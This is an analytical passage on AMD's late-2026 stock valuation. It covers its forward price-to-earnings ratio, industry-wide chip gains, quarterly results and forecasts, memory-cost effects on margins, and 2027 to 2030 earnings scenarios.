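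Falling oil prices and interest rates helped the whole market. Brent crude fell 3.4%, and the yield on 10-year US government bonds slipped from 5.01% to 4.95%. A lower yield makes distant profits worth more today, which matters for a company whose value depends on growth. But the effect was very small, because a fall of that size adds only about 0.6% to the present value of a profit due in 10 years.

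Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, told Reuters that money was "moving back into the AI trade", which fits the broader rebound that week. The Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates for the first time in three years, and Hayes argued that investors saw AI as the only area that could do well if the Fed slowed the economy. AP cited analysts who thought the AI industry would still need plenty of chips even if it adopted more safety measures.

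### What a ratio of 41 means

The forward price-to-earnings ratio is the share price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. AMD's ratio was about 41 on September 21, so at a share price of $613.31, analysts expected earnings of about $15 a share. Nvidia's ratio was 16.3, and the S&P 500's was just under 19.

An investor who bought AMD at that price paid $41 for each dollar of expected annual profit, an earnings yield of 2.4%, compared with 6.1% for Nvidia. Since a 10-year government bond paid 4.95% with far less risk, AMD's price made sense only if its profit kept growing quickly well beyond the following year. At Nvidia's ratio of price to expected profit, AMD would have traded at about $244 and been worth roughly $400 billion.

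AMD's market value implies expected profit of about $24 billion over 12 months, and Nvidia's $5.48 trillion implies about $336 billion. Analysts expected Nvidia to earn almost 14 times as much as AMD, but investors valued it at only five and a half times as much. They were betting that AMD, which had a much smaller share of the market, had more room to grow.

AMD's price-to-earnings ratio was not unusual compared with its 10-year average of 44, but that average is weak support for the price. AMD earned very little for much of the decade, and a company with small profits can have a high ratio without being worth much. Keeping the same ratio at $1 trillion requires far larger increases in profit.

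The ratio is also based on a forecast for a period that includes most of 2027. Sharma reports that analysts expected earnings of $7.68 a share for 2026 alone, and AMD traded at 80 times that figure. So the ratio of 41 depends on earnings nearly doubling.

### Higher earnings or a higher ratio?

A share price equals expected earnings per share multiplied by the forward price-to-earnings ratio. AMD's price rose to 2.85 times its starting value, so the growth multiples of expected earnings and the ratio must multiply to 2.85. In January, the ratio was AMD's $215 share price divided by the earnings per share analysts expected over the next 12 months.

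E was plausibly between about $6.10 and $7.68 a share. The lower figure is the annual rate implied by AMD's non-GAAP profit of $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. The upper figure is analysts' August estimate for 2026, and E was probably no higher because they had raised their forecasts by then. The table splits the year's gain on a logarithmic scale because growth rates multiply.

| Expected earnings in January | Ratio in January | Growth in expected earnings | Growth in the ratio | Part of the gain due to earnings |
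|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.10 | 35 | 2.5 times | 1.2 times | about 85% |
| $6.90 | 31 | 2.2 times | 1.3 times | about 75% |
| $7.68 | 28 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | about 65% |

On these assumptions, AMD's ratio in January was between 28 and 35, and higher expected earnings account for roughly two-thirds to six-sevenths of the gain. The rise in the ratio accounts for the rest.

Most of the increase in expected earnings came from 2027 entering the forecast, so it does not show that AMD had already earned the higher price. In January, "the next 12 months" meant 2026. By late September, it meant a period ending in September 2027, when AMD expects to be shipping Helios in large numbers. Even in the table's lowest case, the estimate for 2026 itself rose by only about a quarter. In January, analysts must already have expected some of the 2027 growth.

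### AMD or the whole industry?

Comparing AMD with other chip stocks is the best way to tell how much of its rise was specific to AMD. The second-quarter figures below come from Quartz. The year-to-date gains come from KSL and TechSpot and were measured during trading on September 21.

| | April to June | January to September 21 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | nearly 200% | 185% |
| Intel | 216% | 208% |
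| Micron | over 240% | |
| Nasdaq | | 15.8% |

AMD's shares would have been at about $249 on September 21 if they had risen only as much as the Nasdaq, and at about $663 if they had risen as much as Intel's. AMD looks exceptional compared with the Nasdaq, but compared with Intel it looks like an average winner in a very good year for its industry.

The semiconductor index lies between these two. It had risen more than 59% for the year by early May. An equal gain would have taken AMD's shares to about $342, and accounts for about a third of their actual rise. This is only a rough estimate of the industry's contribution, because the index kept moving after May and includes AMD.

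At least some of the other two-thirds came from causes outside AMD. Barclays analyst Anshul Gupta told clients at the end of June that investors were moving money out of the hyperscalers and into their suppliers, Quartz reported. AMD and Intel both made nearly all of their net gains for the year in the same three months, although Intel sells few AI accelerators. That shared timing suggests that the main cause was more likely a shortage of CPUs and memory, which let AMD, Intel and the memory maker Micron raise prices, than each company's own merits.

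The effect of AMD's own news is easier to see after June. Between then and September 21, AMD launched Helios, signed Anthropic and said that its data center revenue would more than double in 2027. Its market value rose by about 6%, while Intel's fell by about 8%. At AMD's size, that gap of about 14 percentage points is worth more than $100 billion. It was enough to lift AMD past $1 trillion, but the spring rally had already taken it most of the way there.

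## What must AMD deliver to justify a $1 trillion valuation?

A price of $613 a share makes sense if AMD's revenue reaches about $94 billion in 2027, as its forecasts imply, and then grows by about 40% a year until 2030. In September, AMD's shares traded at 41 times the $15 a share that analysts expected it to earn over the next 12 months. At Nvidia's ratio of 16.3, they would have cost about $244. To justify the higher price, AMD has to earn the $15 and then keep increasing its profit quickly for several more years.

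### The third quarter

AMD's revenue rose 45% from a year earlier to $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026). Data Center revenue rose 97%, or $4.2 billion, to $8.5 billion. This was slightly more than the whole company's increase, because PC and gaming revenue fell by $0.3 billion, more than embedded chip revenue grew.

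The Data Center segment had operating income of $2.9 billion, or 34% of its revenue, up from 25% a year earlier. AMD kept about 43 cents of each added dollar of Data Center revenue as operating income, nearly the same as in the second quarter. This rate has held long enough that a one-off gain is unlikely to explain it.

Both revenue and profit were better than expected. Analysts had forecast revenue of $13.09 billion and non-GAAP earnings of $1.95 a share, 박 reported, and AMD earned $2.09. Still, four quarters at that level would total $8.36 a share, just over half of the $15 implied by the September share price.

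### The forecasts for late 2026 and 2027

AMD expects fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, a non-GAAP gross margin of about 55% and operating expenses of about $3.75 billion, 凤凰网 reported. Analysts had expected $16.23 billion in revenue. A $17 billion quarter would put AMD's revenue above Intel's for the first time, according to Dina's *AMD earnings* (2026).

These forecasts imply earnings of about $2.96 a share. A 55% margin on $17 billion of revenue gives $9.35 billion of gross profit, and subtracting expenses leaves $5.6 billion of operating profit. To get from there to earnings per share, the estimate uses the other income, 13% tax rate and 1.66 billion shares from AMD's August forecast. The same method gives almost exactly the $2.09 that AMD reported for the third quarter.

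The table separates results from forecasts. Dollar amounts are in billions, except earnings per share, and the margins and earnings are non-GAAP.

| Period | Revenue | Data Center revenue | Gross margin | Earnings per share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 34.6 | 16.6 | 52% | $4.17 | Result |
| Q1 2026 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 55% | $1.37 | Result |
| Q2 2026 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 56% | $1.66 | Result |
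| Q3 2026 | 13.4 | 8.5 | 56% | $2.09 | Result |
| Q4 2026 | about 17 | at least 12.2 | about 55% | about $2.96 | AMD's forecast for revenue and margin; the rest calculated from its forecasts |
| 2026 | about 52 | at least 33.3 | about 55% | about $8.08 | Three quarters of results and one of forecasts |
| 2027 | more than 94 | more than 75 | | | Calculated from AMD's forecasts |

Su said on the November call that Data Center revenue would more than double in 2026 from its 2025 level. The segment brought in $21.0 billion in the first three quarters, so it needs at least another $12.2 billion in the fourth.

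AMD expects total revenue to grow more than 80% in 2027. Su said data centers would bring in more than 80% of that year's revenue, according to Eastmoney's translated transcript, while 박 put the share at about 80%. If the growth rate and the data center share are both exactly 80%, revenue would rise from $52 billion to $94 billion, including $75 billion from data centers.

The other businesses would then bring in about $19 billion, the same as in 2026. That is plausible but not certain. AMD expects the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, Kovar reported. A 10% drop in PC and gaming revenue would reduce AMD's revenue by about $1.5 billion. If embedded revenue kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 29%, it would offset $1.2 billion of that.

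Su also expects server revenue to double. Server CPUs and the segment's smaller products will probably bring in about $17 billion in 2026, based on their estimated $3.9 billion in the second quarter and the growth since. If they double to $34 billion, AI chips have to bring in the remaining $41 billion, about two and a half times their 2026 revenue. Su said only that AI revenue would more than double, according to EconoTimes' *AMD expects revenue growth above 80% in 2027 on AI chip demand* (2026). At Bank of America's estimate of $15 billion per gigawatt, three gigawatts of GPUs would bring in $45 billion. The $41 billion is close to that, so AMD's forecast seems to depend on its largest customers installing nearly everything they have planned for the year.

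### Would that produce $15 a share?

The $15 that analysts expected in September covers roughly the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first three quarters of 2027. If AMD earns $2.96 in the fourth quarter, it needs another $12.04 over the next three, or about $4.01 a quarter.

If operating expenses rise to $4.5 billion a quarter and the gross margin stays at 55%, AMD would need revenue of about $22 billion a quarter to produce the earnings that investors were already paying for in September. Quarterly revenues of $18.5 billion, $22 billion, $25.5 billion and $28 billion would total $94 billion for the year, and the first three would average $22 billion. AMD's forecast for 2027 is therefore just about enough to produce those earnings.

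### A year of rising forecasts

AMD published its long-term targets at its analyst day in November 2025 and raised its outlook twice within the next 12 months. The table combines AMD's original targets with Su's remarks on the August and November 2026 earnings calls.

| | November 2025, for the next three to five years | August 2026 | November 2026, for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | Up more than 35% a year | "Substantially above" the earlier target | Up more than 80% |
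| Data Center revenue | Up more than 60% a year | More than double in 2027 | More than 80% of total revenue |
| Server CPU revenue | More than half of the market | Up more than 70% in 2027 | About double |
| Data center AI revenue | Up more than 80% a year | Up "well over 100%" in 2027 | Faster growth than AMD expected in August |
| Operating margin | Above 35% | | |
| Earnings per share | Above $20 | Significantly above $20 within the same period | |

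AMD's original growth targets implied revenue of about $63 billion in 2027, including $43 billion from data centers. Its forecasts now imply about 50% more total revenue and about 77% more data center revenue.

The November forecast raised the August outlook by less than it appears. In August, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon asked how far above double AMD meant by "more than double". Su replied that Data Center growth would be "well over 100%", according to StatementDog. The November forecast implies growth of about 126%, which fits that answer. The clearest change was in servers, where raising the growth forecast from 70% to 100% adds about $5 billion to 2027 revenue.

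AMD's record gives some reason to trust these numbers. In August it forecast that server revenue in the second half of 2026 would grow more than 80% from a year earlier, according to S&P Global, and in the third quarter server revenue more than doubled. But when AMD made its plans in 2025, it did not foresee much of the rise in server demand. AMD could also overestimate demand by a wide margin, and the 2027 forecast depends on a few customers' construction schedules as well as on AMD.

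### How Helios and CPUs affect gross margin

Helios can add a lot of profit and still lower AMD's gross margin. Each Helios rack contains memory, switches, cables and cooling parts that AMD or its partners buy from other companies, and AMD cannot charge as large a markup on those as on its own chips. Early production also wastes more parts. Su said in August that because the product is so complex, she expected yields, the share of units that work, to improve over the first few quarters.

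Server CPUs, by contrast, raise AMD's margin because AMD designs most of what it sells in a CPU, the customer buys the memory separately, and shortages have let AMD charge more. Hu said on the same call that the 2027 margin would depend on the balance between CPUs and AI chips, and that embedded chips should also help.

AMD does not publish margins for these products, so the next table uses invented margins of 62% for servers, 50% for AI chips and 55% for everything else. The revenue figures, in billions of dollars, are estimates based on the results and forecasts above.

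| | Servers | AI chips | Everything else | Company gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 55.8% |
| Q4 2026 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 55.6% |
| 2027 | 34 | 41 | 19 | 55.4% |

The change in mix barely affects the margin here because server and AI chip revenue grow together. If AI chip revenue kept growing but server revenue stayed at $17 billion in 2027, the company's margin would fall to 53.9% and gross profit would be about $10.5 billion lower. An end to the CPU boom would hurt AMD more through lost revenue than through a lower margin.

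AMD forecasts a 55% margin for the fourth quarter, slightly lower than the mix alone would suggest. With the other two margins unchanged, AI chips would need a margin of about 48% to bring the company's margin down to 55%. Early Helios production could easily explain a gap of that size.

With revenue growing 27% in the quarter, gross profit would rise from about $7.5 billion to $9.35 billion despite a one-point fall in gross margin. Operating expenses would grow only about 5%, so the operating margin would rise from 29% to 33%, close to AMD's long-term target of more than 35%.

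The margin on AI chips matters more in 2027, when they could bring in over 40% of revenue. If that margin were five percentage points lower than expected, AMD would lose about $2 billion of gross profit, or $1.07 a share. At 41 times earnings, that would take $44 off the share price.

### What memory prices do to AMD

Each MI455X uses 50% more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than Nvidia's Rubin, so AMD is more exposed to HBM prices. In the example below, where all prices are invented, a GPU sells for $50,000 and contains $9,000 of HBM.

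| | Price | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 50% |
| HBM costs 50% more and AMD absorbs it | $50,000 | $29,500 | $20,500 | 41% |
| HBM costs 50% more and the customer pays the difference | $54,500 | $29,500 | $25,000 | 46% |
| HBM price unchanged, a third less memory, customer gets the saving | $47,000 | $22,000 | $25,000 | 53% |

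AMD's gross margin can fall by four points without a loss of profit if AMD raises its price by exactly the added cost of memory. Investors who see a lower margin in 2027 will need to know whether AMD is passing on its costs or absorbing them. To keep a 50% margin after memory prices rise, AMD would have to charge $59,000, and Nvidia's GPU, which has less memory, could then be the better deal. Customers also consider the cost of the whole rack over its lifetime, so AMD can charge for extra memory only where it improves performance enough to pay for itself.

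Memory supply limits how many GPUs AMD can sell. Three gigawatts could take about 864,000 GPUs if each 72-GPU rack uses 250 kilowatts. If each GPU had 12 stacks of HBM4 memory, they would need more than 10 million stacks. A 10% shortfall would mean about 1,200 fewer racks, worth $4.5 billion at $15 billion per gigawatt. The actual requirement is lower because most of Meta's GPUs have a third as much memory as an MI455X.

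AMD could get more chips from the same number of memory stacks by shifting some production from the MI455X to the cheaper MI450X, since three MI450X chips use as many stacks as two MI455X chips. But the MI450X needs faster stacks, and memory makers may not be able to supply enough of them.

In November, Su said prices were also rising for components other than memory and that demand still exceeded supply, according to *AMD强劲财报刺激盘后股价大涨，预计明年营收增超80%* (郑, 2026). This is consistent with her confidence in August about HBM for 2027, because AMD can have enough memory to meet its forecast even if customers want more than that. But it would then have little spare supply if a shipment were late or faulty.

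Expensive memory also hurts AMD's PC business. Su blamed higher memory and component prices for slower PC sales late in the third quarter. AMD can pass some of the cost of HBM on to AI laboratories that badly need GPUs, but households can delay replacing a laptop when prices rise.

### Three scenarios for 2027

The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. They use the same tax rate, other income and share count as the fourth-quarter estimate. Like AMD's non-GAAP earnings, they exclude the cost of employees' stock awards and the customer warrants.

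In the weak scenario, data center delays push many Helios racks into 2028, and some CPU buyers cancel duplicate orders. In the middle scenario, AMD meets the minimum of its forecast. In the strong scenario, customers install more than three gigawatts, and Helios becomes cheaper to make.

| | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2027 | $75 billion | $94 billion | $105 billion |
| Gross margin | 52% | 55% | 56% |
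| Operating expenses | $18 billion | $19 billion | $20 billion |
| Earnings per share | $11.11 | $17.25 | $20.45 |
| Share price at 16.3 times earnings | $181 | $281 | $333 |
| Share price at 30 times earnings | $333 | $518 | $614 |
| Share price at 41 times earnings | $456 | $707 | $838 |
| Ratio needed for $613 | 55 | 36 | 30 |

Operating expenses grow by roughly 30% to 45% in these scenarios. AMD has been increasing its spending at about that pace and is also buying World Labs, which develops AI models of physical spaces, for $8.2 billion.

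The price-to-earnings ratio would probably move in the same direction as earnings. Investors would be unlikely to pay 41 times earnings for a company that had just missed its forecast by $19 billion, so in the weak scenario the share price would more likely be between $181 and $333, for a market value of about $300 billion to $540 billion. In the strong scenario, AMD could be worth $1 trillion even if its ratio fell to 30. In the middle scenario, AMD could do everything it has promised for 2027 and still be worth only $845 billion at 30 times earnings.

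Analysts' published estimates fall mostly between the weak and strong scenarios. The $15 a share they expected in September is roughly consistent with the middle scenario, because it covers a period that starts three months before 2027 and AMD's earnings are lower in those months. Cantor's C.J. Muse estimated in August that Instinct revenue would be $30 billion. With another $34 billion from servers and $19 billion from everything else, AMD would have revenue of $83 billion and earn about $14 a share on the middle scenario's margin and expenses. Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya's figures imply $45 billion of Instinct revenue, which would raise total revenue to $98 billion and earnings to more than $18 a share.

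In the middle scenario, each percentage point of gross margin adds about 49 cents to 2027 earnings per share, and each extra $1 billion of revenue adds about 29 cents if expenses don't change. A delay that moved $10 billion of Helios sales into 2028 would therefore reduce 2027 earnings about as much as a six-point fall in gross margin.

### Growth after 2027

A price-to-earnings ratio well above the market's average has to fall eventually, so a buyer at $613 needs earnings to grow enough to make up for it. To return 10% a year, which is reasonable for a risky stock when government bonds pay about 5%, the share price would have to reach about $836 by the start of 2030.

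The next table shows what AMD would have to earn in 2030 to support that price. It uses a 35% operating margin, which is AMD's long-term target, and a 13% tax rate. The share count of 1.98 billion includes all the shares that OpenAI and Meta could receive.

| Price-to-earnings ratio at the start of 2030 | Earnings per share needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 | Yearly growth needed after 2027 |
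|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 | $51 | $334 billion | 53% |
| 20 | $42 | $272 billion | 42% |
| 25 | $33 | $217 billion | 32% |
| 30 | $28 | $181 billion | 24% |

At a ratio of 20, slightly above the S&P 500's in September 2026, AMD would need $272 billion in revenue, almost eight times its 2025 revenue. It would have about that much if it met all its ambitions. Half of the $220 billion server CPU market it expects would bring in $110 billion. AI revenue would be between $132 billion and $151 billion after five years of 80% growth, and the other businesses would bring in $29 billion if they grew 10% a year. The total is $271 billion to $290 billion.

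AMD's management expects growth of this kind. Su said in August that the market for all the computing chips AMD sells would grow about 40% a year and approach $2 trillion by 2030, and that AMD would grow faster than the market. If AMD grew exactly 40% a year from $94 billion, it would reach $258 billion in 2030, slightly less than the buyer needs at a ratio of 20.

So the September price was not absurd, but it left very little room for disappointment. AMD would have to take share from Nvidia or the makers of custom chips, keep most of its gains against Intel and Arm, and hold a 35% operating margin while doing both. The market forecasts, which have changed a great deal within a year, would also have to come true. A buyer who expected investors to still pay 30 times earnings in 2030 could accept much slower growth, but investors normally pay that much only if they expect fast growth to continue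 into the 2030s.

### The share price since September

AMD did not stay above $1 trillion. The *Foreign Policy Journal*'s valuation of the customer warrants on November 24 implies a share price of about $454 that day. With 1,632 million shares, AMD was worth about $740 billion going into December, 26% less than at the close on September 21. The share price would have to rise by about 35% for AMD to return to $1 trillion.

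Part of the fall came before the November results, during a wider sell-off. Investors worried about the return on AI spending, how long the largest technology companies could sustain that spending, and how expensive chip stocks had become, according to 金融界's *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026). Nvidia's market value rose on November 3 but, at $4.98 trillion, was still about 9% lower than on September 21.

AMD's shares rose 3.65% on November 3, before the company published its results, and as much as 9% more in after-hours trading. Investors liked the new forecasts, but three weeks later the shares were still far below their September price. Expected earnings had risen since September, so the price-to-earnings ratio had fallen even more than the share price. A price of $454 is about 26 times the middle scenario's earnings of $17.25 per share.

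At the lower price of $454, a buyer who wants the same 10% annual return and expects a ratio of 20 in 2030 needs AMD's revenue to reach about $198 billion that year. Revenue would have to grow 28% a year instead of 42% from the $94 billion implied for 2027.
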